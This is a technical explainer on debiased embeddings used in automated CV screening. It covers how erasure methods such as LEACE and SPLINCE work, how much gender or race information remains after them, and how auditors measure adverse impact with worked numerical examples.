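# Debiased embeddings in automated CV screening: residual bias, evidence of discrimination and what an audit should cover

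## What is a debiased embedding, and how is it used to screen CVs?

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a document. Software trained on large amounts of text produces the numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Employers and recruitment firms use embeddings to compare CVs with job descriptions, usually to decide which applicants a recruiter will look at first, or at all. A debiased embedding is one that a developer has altered to remove information about a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law restricts discrimination. The alteration may not remove all of this information, and hiring may not become fairer even if it does.

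### Comparing texts as numbers

Older screening software mostly counted shared keywords, so it missed applicants who described the right skills in other words. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) gives the example of "statistical modeling with Python" and "machine learning using scikit-learn" (scikit-learn is a Python library). The phrases share no keywords, but their embeddings can be close together.

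The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the two lists' lengths multiplied together. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match.

In an invented example with only three numbers per text, the job description is (3, 4, 0), CV A is (4, 3, 0) and CV B is (0, 3, 4). As a vector, each list has length 5.

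- CV A: (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- CV B: (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 12/25 = 0.48

CV A ranks first. Doubling every number in a CV's list would leave its score unchanged, because the division cancels the length out.

Real embeddings are much longer, and a person can rarely say what any single number in them stands for. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the staffing company ManpowerGroup whose embeddings have 768 numbers. The model splits a text into words and pieces of words, computes a list of numbers for each based on the surrounding text, averages the lists, and scales the average to a vector of length 1. The averaging does not separate skills from the rest of the text, so a sports club, a turn of phrase or a first name will also shift the result unless it has been removed first.

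### The path of a CV through the system

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) divides screening into five stages: parsing, representation, scoring, shortlisting and the final decision. Parsing extracts text from a PDF or web form and sorts it into fields. At ManpowerGroup, a large language model parses CVs by rewriting each one under fixed headings (role, skills, expertise, education, domains) and translating it into English where necessary. It processes job descriptions in much the same way, leaving out contact details, salary, dates and soft skills. The embedding model then converts the structured text into numbers. The firm can embed its CVs in advance, so a new vacancy needs only one new embedding.

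One of the two main ways to score CVs is to rank them by cosine similarity to the job description. Yashwant and colleagues combine this ranking with a keyword ranking, because requirements such as a welding licence or driving permit need an exact match. They also filter out candidates who live too far away or are unavailable.

The other form feeds the embedding to a model trained on past decisions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, built one for university admissions, where the steps are the same. They extracted the text of 1,112 applications to a master's programme and embedded the CVs, essays, reference letters and transcripts. They then added known amounts of bias to the scores that admissions officers had given and fitted a regression to the results. The regression gives a weight to each of the roughly 1,000 numbers in the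 embedding and predicts an applicant's score by adding up the weighted numbers. In hiring, the model often predicts a recruiter's response instead. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, trained a neural network to predict which applicants to eight American IT firms had received a callback.

The two forms overlap. Yashwant and colleagues also tuned their embedding model on North American records, moving the embeddings of jobs closer to those of candidates who had progressed in the selection process for them, so the tuned model's similarity rankings partly reflect past selection. They describe the records as "noisy proxies of true semantic fit", affected by candidates who failed to turn up and by clients' preferences, and they withhold the size of the training set as proprietary. A buyer told that a product "only measures similarity" should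 ask what data the vendor used to tune the embedding.

The system then applies a cutoff. *Synapse* (2026), a system for job seekers, keeps the 25 vacancies closest to a CV, while an employer's system keeps the CVs closest to a vacancy. With a cutoff of 25, the candidate ranked 26th may be dropped for scoring a thousandth of a point less than the 25th. Recruiters review the shortlist and make the final decision, but they will miss qualified applicants below the cutoff unless they also check those CVs.

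Language models are now used for much more than parsing. *ConFit v3* (2026) uses one to re-rank CVs, prompting it to summarise the job description, assess each CV, compare the candidates and list them from best to worst fit. Punzi and colleagues note that a few systems go further and use a single model to extract, represent and score the information in one interaction. Each of these changes limits what a debiased embedding can do. If a language model re-ranks the full CVs, it reads the original wording regardless of what the developer has removed from the embedding, so the embedding affects only which candidates reach the re-ranking stage.

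### Where debiasing can enter

Developers can intervene in the text, the embedding, the scoring model or the final ranking. Scrubbing the text means removing explicit signs of a protected attribute before the software computes the embedding. Parasurama and Sedoc deleted names, email addresses and web links, then words such as "waitress", then hobbies. Developers can also change the numbers in the embedding, for instance by removing the part that separates male from female words. They can constrain the scoring model during training, or reorder its output afterwards. LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters reorders each list of candidates to give it a certain gender distribution.

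Scrubbing and debiasing an embedding withhold information from the scoring step, but the outcome still depends on how that step uses what remains. Reordering candidates to meet a target sets the outcome directly, but the developer must know or guess each candidate's group, and the law in some places limits using that information this way.

### Three sources of unfairness

Debiasing methods were first developed to address stereotyped associations. Word embeddings trained on ordinary text had linked "computer programmer" with "man" and "homemaker" with "woman". Parasurama and Sedoc point out that such associations could affect a similarity ranking, because job advertisements often contain gendered wording and one written in masculine language may lie closer to men's CVs.

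In a second invented example, the first two numbers measure skills and the third measures masculine phrasing. The advertisement is (2, 2, 1), a man's CV is (2, 2, 1) and an equally skilled woman's is (2, 2, −1). All three have length 3, so the man's CV scores 9/9 = 1.00 and the woman's 7/9 = 0.78. If the third number is deleted, both score 1.00. Debiasing is meant to have this effect, but in a real embedding the gendered information is spread across many numbers and overlaps with the information about skills.

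Label bias, by contrast, comes from unfairness in the past human judgements that a model learns to predict. If a recruiter favoured men, a model trained on that recruiter's decisions becomes more accurate by rewarding whatever marks a CV as a man's. Even without names or pronouns, it can use proxies, which are features, such as a hobby or a school, that reveal gender without stating it. Correcting stereotypes in the embedding doesn't change the recruiter's past decisions, but it could stop the model from learning their bias if it left the model unable to tell men's CVs from women's. Parasurama and Sedoc consider both biased data and a model that can distinguish the groups necessary for this kind of bias. This is the best argument for debiased embeddings in hiring, but it depends on how completely debiasing removes information about gender. Parasurama and Sedoc expect general-purpose debiased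 models to be of little help against biased hiring data.

Unfairness can also arise when the past judgements were fair but the embedding lacks job-relevant information. Suppose that public service experience matters for a post, that more women than men have it, and that the embedding captures it badly. Isley and colleagues show that a model will then use gendered features as a proxy for that experience. It will therefore underrate a man with a long record of service and overrate a woman with none.

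Their admissions data include an example of this. Even with no bias added to the officers' scores, the model rated applications an average of 0.64 points lower, on a scale from 4 to 20, when the researchers rewrote them to appear male. The margin of error was 0.56 points, so the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. Models with a broader set of features showed virtually no such difference, which supports the explanation. The size of the effect is specific to one master's programme, but the same mechanism can operate wherever information is missing, and a CV alone contains less information than a file with transcripts and three reference letters.

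Label bias and missing information can look identical to an outsider. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which penalised CVs containing the word "women's" (as in "women's chess club captain"), is the best-known example of algorithmic bias in recruitment, and most accounts blame the company's past hiring. Isley and colleagues argue that missing job-relevant features could have produced the same penalty. The public facts are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and the remedy depends on the cause. A developer can address label bias by looking for better labels or trying to hide the attribute from the model. If information is missing, hiding the attribute removes a proxy for that information without supplying the information itself.

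### Measuring the outcome

Auditors can't see any of these causes in a single score, so they compare groups. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a post, and 60 of the men and 21 of the women pass screening. Among the applicants, 80 men and 40 women are qualified, and 48 of the qualified men and 18 of the qualified women pass.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of a group's applicants who pass | Men 60/200 = 30%; women 21/100 = 21% |
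| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate | 21% / 30% = 0.70 |
| Four-fifths rule of thumb | An impact ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign | 0.70 < 0.80 |
| Qualified-applicant gap | Difference between groups in the share of qualified applicants who pass | 48/80 − 18/40 = 60% − 45% = 15 percentage points |

The four-fifths threshold comes from the 1978 American guidelines on employee selection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2026) illustrate it with a process that selects 67% of Black and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.74. They also observe that many developers of fairness methods refer to the rule as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law, but a rule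 of thumb is too rough for that purpose. The ratio is useful even without the guidelines, which may not last. The Justice Department called them unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), and a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

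A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the employer in the example passed nine more women, all of them unqualified, the women's selection rate would rise to 30% and the impact ratio to a perfect 1.00, but the qualified-applicant gap would stay at 15 points. This gap, also called the true positive rate gap, is closer to what most people mean by fair screening, but measuring it requires someone to decide who was qualified. If the recruiters whose decisions trained the model also make that judgement, label bias distorts the measure too.

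### Why the stakes are high

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, including systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", as quoted by Punzi and colleagues, and it imposes legal duties on suppliers. The practical case for this classification is that automated CV screening may be the only assessment most applicants get. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) describes automated CV scoring as a coarse filter that works on limited information. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average vacancy attracts more than 100 candidates. A staffing firm also runs the same embedding model on many clients' vacancies, so a candidate whom the model underrates can be disadvantaged repeatedly.

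Manual screening is a flawed baseline for judging automated systems. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) notes that recruiters sometimes face tens of thousands of CVs and overlook highly qualified people among them. People also discriminate. In a well-known American experiment, applications with names suggesting a Black applicant drew significantly fewer callbacks than identical ones with names suggesting a white applicant. An automated system could reduce both problems.

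Its mistakes are harder to notice, however, because screening decisions shape the data that later systems learn from. Fabris and colleagues describe this loop, in which outcomes such as how long employees stay in a job become targets for the next screening model to predict. Only people who got the job have such a record, so an applicant whom the cutoff wrongly removed leaves no performance data that could expose the error.

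## What do debiasing methods remove, and what do they guarantee?

Most methods for debiasing an embedding remove one or more directions from it. A direction is a fixed combination of the embedding's numbers, and the methods remove those on which, for example, men's and women's CVs differ. The best-understood methods guarantee that both groups have the same average embedding afterwards. This prevents linear models, which add up weighted numbers, from predicting a person's group better than a constant guess would. More complex models may still predict it better. The guarantee covers only the data that the developer used to fit the method and the attribute that they labelled.

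### Early methods

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, removed a gender direction from embeddings of single words. They took pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted one word's numbers from the other's, and looked for the direction that the differences had in common. They then removed this direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as "programmer". If g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and w is the embedding of a word, the new embedding is

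w − (w·g)g

Here w·g is found by multiplying the matching numbers in w and g and adding the results, and it measures how far the word points in the gender direction. A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which differ in gender by definition, so that both words were equally close to each neutral word.

To test the result, the researchers generated analogies to "she is to he" and asked ten people whether each pair reflected a stereotype. Before debiasing, all ten flagged the pair "midwife" and "doctor". Afterwards, eight still flagged "hostess" and "bartender". The method could not ensure that a direction found from a few word pairs captured every difference between the groups.

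Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds the directions from labelled examples instead. The developer trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings, deletes the direction that the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. The developer repeats these steps until the classifier does no better than guessing.

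This can destroy a lot of useful information. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives an example with four points, which here stand for CVs. The first number measures a skill unrelated to gender, and the second mixes that skill with gendered wording. The women's CVs are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the men's are (1, 0) and (−1, −2).

A classifier that subtracts the second number from the first gets +1 for each woman and −1 for each man, so it identifies gender perfectly. Deleting its direction replaces both numbers in each CV with their average, which is 1.5 or −0.5 for the women and 0.5 or −1.5 for the men. The women's values are still one point higher on average, so a second classifier can predict gender better than chance. Deleting that classifier's direction as well leaves (0, 0) for everyone, which removes the information about skill as well as gender.

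Something similar happens in real embeddings. Belrose and colleagues used the method to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the embeddings of the language model BERT. After 20 rounds it had deleted 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by guessing. Their own method, LEACE, deleted 17 dimensions.

### Why equal averages defeat linear models

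LEACE relies on a proof that embeddings are linearly guarded exactly when the groups have the same average embedding. Linear guardedness means that no linear model can predict the attribute from the embedding with a lower average loss than a constant guess. The loss is a penalty for each wrong or uncertain prediction. The proof covers every convex loss, including squared error and the loss used in logistic regression.

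Suppose first that both groups have the same average embedding. A linear model gives a CV the score b + w·x, where x is the embedding, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A group's average score depends only on its average embedding, so both groups have the same average score. If the loss is convex and everyone in a group has the same correct answer, replacing their scores with the group's average never increases the average loss. For example, if the correct answer is 1, scores of 0.2 and 0.8 have squared errors of 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34, while two scores of 0.5 have an average of 0.25. The model would therefore do at least as well by giving everyone in both groups the same constant score.

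Now suppose that the averages differ. Let z be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let p be the share of women, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average embeddings of women and men. Start a logistic regression at the best constant guess, with all its weights at zero. The slope of the loss as the weights begin to change is

E[(p − z)x] = −Cov(x, z) = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where E stands for an average over everyone and Cov for covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. If μ₁ and μ₀ differ, the slope is not zero, so a small change in the weights reduces the loss and the constant guess is no longer the best prediction. Linear guardedness therefore requires equal averages. The equation also shows that zero covariance between the embedding and the attribute is another form of the same condition.

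### How LEACE works

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

- x is the original embedding of a CV, and r(x) is the debiased one.
- μ is the average embedding of all the CVs in the fitting data. Subtracting it centres the data on zero.
- W is a "whitening" matrix. It transforms the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two numbers are correlated.
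- P is a projection that keeps only the part of the whitened data that covaries with the attribute. With two groups, this part is a single direction.
- W⁺ reverses the whitening, so that the formula can subtract the result from the original embedding.

With two groups, and provided that the covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − s(x)d, where s(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

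The vector d is the average embedding of the women's CVs minus that of the men's. The linear score s(x) measures how much a CV resembles the women's CVs, and is scaled so that women score exactly 1 more than men on average. Subtracting s(x) times d from each embedding therefore reduces the difference between the two averages by d, to zero.

In the four-CV example, d is (0, 2), and s(x) is 0.5 for each woman and −0.5 for each man. LEACE subtracts (0, 1) from the women's CVs and adds it to the men's. Deleting the second number would also make the two groups' averages equal, but with a larger mean squared change to the CVs.

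| CV | Original | Second number deleted | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man 2 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 1 |

LEACE keeps the skill and uses it to rebuild part of the second number. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) can achieve linear guardedness with a smaller average squared change. Developers need gender labels to fit the map, but not to apply it to new CVs. This is useful in hiring, where employers may not know applicants' gender or may not be allowed to use it.

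### What equal averages leave behind

LEACE happens to make the two groups identical in the four-CV example, but it usually doesn't, because groups with the same average can differ in other ways.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and each embedding has two numbers. The first averages +0.6 in group A and −0.6 in group B. The second averages zero in both, but its variance is 0.5 in group A and 1.5 in group B. Across both groups combined, each number has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, so the total covariance is the identity matrix and whitening changes nothing.

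Only the first number covaries with the group, so P keeps the first number and LEACE subtracts it:

r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁, 0) = (0, x₂)

Both groups now average (0, 0), and a logistic regression trained on these embeddings can do no better than always guessing the same group. But the average of x₂ squared is 0.5 in group A and 1.5 in group B. A model that can compute or approximate squares, as a neural network can, can use this difference. If the numbers follow normal distributions, guessing "group B" whenever x₂ squared exceeds 0.82 is right 63% of the time. Before erasure, a cutoff at zero on the first number would have been right 77% of the time, so LEACE has removed much of the information about group membership but far from all of it.

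The difference in spread also matters when a linear model produces the scores, because screening systems apply cutoffs. Suppose the score is x₂ and applicants need more than 1 to pass. About 21% of group B will pass but 8% of group A, an impact ratio of 0.38, even though the two groups have the same average score. He, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score used for ranking can still carry information about group membership when the group means are equal. Belrose and colleagues call equal average scores "statistical parity", but in employment the term often means equal selection rates, which LEACE does not guarantee.

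Ranking by cosine similarity can also produce a gap in average scores after erasure, because dividing by the length of a CV's embedding is not a linear operation. Suppose that after erasure every man's CV is (1, 1), while half of the women's are (1, 0) and half are (1, 2), so both groups average (1, 1). For a job description of (0, 1), the sum of products is 1 for each man and 0 or 2 for each woman, so both groups average 1. The cosine similarity is 0.71 for each man and 0 or 0.89 for each woman, so the women average only 0.45. A developer can avoid this by scaling the embeddings to length 1, then applying LEACE, then ranking by the sum of products without rescaling. The average scores will then be equal on the fitting data, although cutoffs can still produce unequal selection rates.

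### SPLINCE and the choice between projections

LEACE makes the smallest change overall, but it ignores which information the employer needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, called SPLICE in the paper's first version. SPLINCE makes the embedding's covariance with the protected attribute zero while leaving its covariance with a chosen label unchanged. In hiring, the label might be whether a recruiter called the applicant back. SPLINCE is the projection that meets both requirements with the least change to the embeddings. No such projection exists if the covariance with callbacks points in the same direction as the covariance with gender, because the method would have to remove and preserve the same direction.

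Holstege and colleagues also proved a theorem that limits how much this can improve screening. The kernel of a projection is the set of vectors that it turns into zero, which is the information it discards. If two projections have the same kernel and a developer retrains an unregularised linear model on the output of each, the two models will make identical predictions. He and colleagues point out that with two groups, LEACE and SPLINCE have the same kernel, which is the line along the difference between the group averages.

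If two projections have the same kernel, any two CVs that become identical under one also become identical under the other, so a linear map can convert either set of outputs into the other. For any weights a model puts on the first set, there are weights for the second that give each applicant the same score as the first. If the weights are unrestricted, training will find the same best predictions in both cases.

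The theorem doesn't apply if the developer uses regularisation, which penalises large weights, because the counterpart weights may be larger. It also doesn't apply if the developer keeps a scoring model trained on the original embeddings. Holstege and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on tests that include predicting occupations from biographies. With two groups, any advantage over LEACE must come from a setting that the theorem doesn't cover.

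Ranking by similarity is another such setting, because no model is retrained. For example, two projections might both discard the third of three numbers, but one replaces it with zero and the other with a copy of the first number. The first two numbers are (1, 0) for CV A, (0, 1) for CV B and (1, 1) for the job description.

| | Third number becomes zero | Third number copies the first |
|---|---|---|
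| CV A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| CV B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Job description | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Similarity of A to the job | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Similarity of B to the job | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The CVs tie under the first projection, but A scores clearly higher under the second. Switching from LEACE to SPLINCE could therefore change the shortlist for a vendor that ranks by cosine similarity, but it may bring no benefit to one that retrains an ordinary linear scorer.

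### Adversarial training and other nonlinear methods

Adversarial training, an older approach, tries to defeat more complex models by changing the embedding model itself. The developer trains three parts together: an encoder that produces the embedding, a model that performs the main task, and an adversary that predicts the protected attribute. Neural networks learn by adjusting their weights according to a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. In training with gradient reversal, the adversary adjusts its own weights to predict gender better. A layer between the adversary and the encoder then flips the sign of the gradient, so that the encoder adjusts its weights to make the adversary's predictions worse. In effect the encoder minimises

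task loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ sets how much importance the developer gives to hiding the attribute.

The encoder is trained only to prevent its training adversary from recovering the information, so this method doesn't guarantee that other models can't recover it. Belrose and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg found that new adversaries, trained after the encoder was finished, often could. The training can also be difficult to get right, and it requires access to the encoder, which an employer buying embeddings from a vendor may not have.

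Other researchers have extended projection methods by first transforming the embedding with a kernel function, which adds nonlinear features such as squares. They then remove linear information about the attribute from the expanded set of features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this protects only against models that are linear in those features. Their method, Obliviator, repeatedly trains an encoder to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the embedding and the attribute. With suitable kernel functions, a value of exactly zero would mean that the two are independent, so no model could predict the attribute from the embedding. But the method has to estimate the measure from a sample and balance reducing it against keeping useful information, so developers can't assume that it will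 reach zero.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) applies LEACE, then removes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. In the example with groups A and B, the second step would delete x₂ and leave nothing. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the loss is much smaller, but subtler differences can survive. The method then trains a nonlinear probe and shifts each embedding in repeated rounds to weaken the probe's prediction, using only directions in which nearby unedited embeddings vary. It retrains the probe every eight rounds to find information the previous one missed.

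These steps work much better than LEACE alone against the probes the researchers tried. Across 39 text settings, a nonlinear probe beat the majority guess by an average of 18 to 19 points after LEACE and by less than 2 after the full method. Avitan and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as measurements with one kind of probe, not as guarantees. Belrose and colleagues suspect that a developer cannot guarantee removal in general without knowing in detail how the data arose, because an embedding could in principle contain information about the attribute in a form as hard to decode as an encrypted message. This is a conjecture, but it is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises to remove all information about the attribute while keeping the embedding useful.

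### Data, labels and qualified applicants

Even against linear models, the guarantee holds exactly only for the CVs that the developer used to fit the method. Averages vary a little between samples, so new CVs will show some difference between groups. He and colleagues calculate that, when the original difference is strong, the square of the remaining difference is proportional to the number of dimensions and inversely proportional to the number of CVs used for fitting. Fitting LEACE on 1,000 CVs instead of 10,000 would therefore make the remaining difference about three times as large. This calculation assumes that the new CVs come from the same population. A map fitted on software engineers' CVs may not make the averages equal for nurses, whose CVs may differ by gender in other directions.

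For the same reason, a vendor proves nothing by running a linear probe on the data used to fit the debiasing method. A fully trained logistic regression probe will perform at chance level on that data by construction. A test on separate CVs is informative, but it can reveal only leakage that the tester's type of probe can detect.

The method also removes only what the labels describe. A developer who labels CVs by gender has not tried to remove race or disability, and removing two attributes separately may not protect combinations of them. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black women, white men, Black men and white women, and that one number in the embedding averages +1 for the first two groups and −1 for the other two. Women and men both average zero, as do Black and white applicants, so LEACE would not change the number whether the labels were for gender or race. The developer would have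 to label the four groups separately to remove the difference. For age, which is continuous, Belrose and colleagues extend LEACE only to linear regression with squared error, so the guarantee is narrower.

Making men's and women's average scores equal across all applicants can also give equally qualified men and women different scores. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women are qualified, and that in both groups a linear score is on average 10 points higher for qualified applicants than for unqualified ones. Qualifications then add 6 points to the men's average and 4 to the women's. If debiasing has made the overall averages equal, women must score on average 2 points more than equally qualified men. In an occupation where a larger share of women than men are qualified, women would score lower than equally qualified men.

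He et al. proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Whenever the groups differ in how many people are qualified, an embedding whose overall averages are equal across groups either loses its linear information about qualifications or still contains linear information about the attribute among equally qualified people. This applies to both SPLINCE and LEACE. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, makes the group averages equal separately among the qualified and the unqualified, but allows the overall averages to differ. Using it in hiring requires a reliable record of who was qualified, which past recruiters' decisions may not provide.

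## What information about gender or race remains after debiasing?

Linear debiasing leaves much information about gender in text embeddings. In a 2026 test on online biographies, a small neural network identified the person's gender 74% of the time after debiasing with LEACE, while always guessing the more common gender would have been right 54% of the time. Newer methods reduce the network's accuracy to close to 54%. However, those tests pool all occupations, while a recruiter compares people applying for the same job. If men and women tend to work in different occupations, an embedding that hides gender overall but still predicts occupation will reveal some information about gender among people in the same occupation. There is less evidence on race, and much of it comes from tweets.

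### Early evidence from word embeddings

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two sets of debiased word embeddings. One came from the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which removes a gender direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral. The other came from GN-GloVe, a 2018 method that trains embeddings from scratch and pushes gender information into the last number of each word's vector, so that users can drop that number.

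The researchers scored each word's original bias by how far it pointed from "she" towards "he" before debiasing. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and had an algorithm sort the debiased versions into two clusters, using only the distances between them. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. For each profession in a list, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours were stereotypically male words and compared that count with the profession's original bias.

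| Test | Gender direction deleted: before → after | GN-GloVe: ordinary → debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender (chance is 50%) | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier's accuracy on new words | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation of a profession's original bias with its male neighbours | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

Deleting the gender direction from an embedding hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg warned that a CV classifier trained on biased decisions could use such associations as proxies for gender.

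The percentages describe the most gendered words in the vocabulary and would be lower for typical words. The female list included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and no sensible method would remove their association with women. The result for professions is more relevant to hiring, because the researchers did not choose the professions for being strongly gendered.

LEACE partly fixed the problem by making the groups' averages equal, which means two distinct clusters can no longer match the two groups exactly. But the 2019 classifier could draw curved boundaries, so it might still have told the groups apart after LEACE.

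### Recovering gender from current text embeddings

Debiasing has to remove a strong signal. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) found substantial gender information in all nine embedding models it studied, and some of that information remained after scrubbing. Isley and colleagues could tell men from women almost perfectly from the embeddings of admissions files.

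Most tests of what remains after debiasing use Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. Avitan and colleagues drew 12,000 of them, computed embeddings with 13 language models, and tested a nonlinear probe on biographies they had not used for fitting. After debiasing with LEACE, the probe's accuracy at predicting gender ranged from 53.9% for one of Google's Gemma models, which is no better than always guessing the majority gender, to 88.9% for one of Meta's Llama models. A vendor's good result for one embedding model is therefore weak evidence about another.

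The next step of the researchers' method, which deletes two more directions, reduced the probe's average accuracy from 74.3% to 68.7%. The full method reduced it to 53.9%, while occupation prediction accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. That result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose each model's stopping point by its performance on the test data and tested with a smaller probe than the one the method had trained against. The embeddings also came from the middle layers of general language models, while screening software usually relies on models built for comparing texts.

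Two other papers use BERT embeddings, which have 768 numbers each. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) applies LEACE and then searches for a projection that makes the whole distribution of men's embeddings match that of women's. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains two networks together, an encoder that turns the embedding into a new list of numbers and a decoder that has to rebuild the original from that list and the person's gender. Since the decoder already has the gender, the encoder can leave it out, and the training penalises any dependence between the new list and gender.

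| Embeddings of biographies from BERT | Gender identified | Occupation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

Guessing the majority gender is right about 54% of the time here. The two set-ups differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little, but the newer method clearly keeps more information about occupation. The trade-off varied with the language model. On a Llama model, Simai and colleagues kept occupation accuracy at about 81%, but gender could still be predicted with about 63% accuracy.

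They also proved that if the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and the new list is completely independent of gender, then the list contains everything except gender. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of gender. Occupation is not independent of gender in these biographies or in most labour markets, and the researchers acknowledge that the assumption is idealised.

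For race, both teams used tweets that other researchers had labelled by dialect, either African-American English or Standard American English. Saillenfest and Lemberger reduced a nonlinear probe's accuracy from 88% to about 57%, where chance is 50%, and two earlier methods reduced it to 54%. These figures give little idea of how much a debiased CV embedding would reveal about race, because applicants write CVs in formal language and the clues are more likely to be places, schools and associations than dialect.

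### Leakage within an occupation

A recruiter with an engineering vacancy needs to know how much information about gender or race remains among engineers, because most of the applicants will be engineers. A probe that pools all occupations doesn't measure this. He and colleagues proved that equal averages overall conflict with equal averages among qualified applicants. Their theorem covers any yes-or-no label associated with the attribute, so the conflict also applies to occupations.

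Suppose that 80% of the men and 20% of the women in a pool of CVs are engineers. A linear score rates engineers 1 point above other people of the same sex, on average. Let m be the average score of men in other occupations and w that of women in other occupations. The overall averages are

men: m + 0.8 × 1 

women: w + 0.2 × 1

Linear guardedness makes these equal, so m − w = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. This means men score 0.6 points below women in the same occupation. Setting m to zero gives the following averages.

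| | Engineers | Other occupations | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.0 = 0.8 |
| Women | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.8 |

A linear probe trained on the whole pool cannot predict gender from this score, but one trained only on the engineers can, because the women among them score higher. An employer applying a cutoff would see the same gap. If scores in each of the four groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a cutoff of 1.5 would pass 54% of the female engineers and 31% of the male engineers, an impact ratio of 0.57. The gap comes from the debiasing rather than from any difference in skill. Debiasing had to cancel the advantage men had from being engineers more often, and a linear method can only do that by shifting every man's score relative to every woman's, or by giving men less credit for being engineers.

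Giving men less credit than women for engineering experience doesn't solve the problem either. Men and women in other occupations could have equal scores if that experience raised women's scores four times as much as men's, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. But the whole gap would then be among engineers, where women would score 3 points higher than men for every point that experience added to a man's score.

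Developers could avoid this gap by fitting the method only on engineers' CVs, but a similar gap would then arise from any relevant difference between male and female engineers. For example, if more of the men had senior experience, a guarded score that rewarded seniority would have to rank senior men below senior women, or junior men below junior women.

Stronger debiasing doesn't remove the conflict. He and colleagues also proved a version for embeddings that are completely independent of gender. If such an embedding still contains information about occupation, and occupation is associated with gender, then the embedding must depend on gender within at least one occupation. Otherwise, an embedding that showed someone was probably an engineer would also show that they were probably a man, which contradicts independence. To the extent that the methods in the BERT results above made the biographies'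 embeddings independent of gender, the remaining information about occupation implies that those embeddings depend on gender within at least one occupation.

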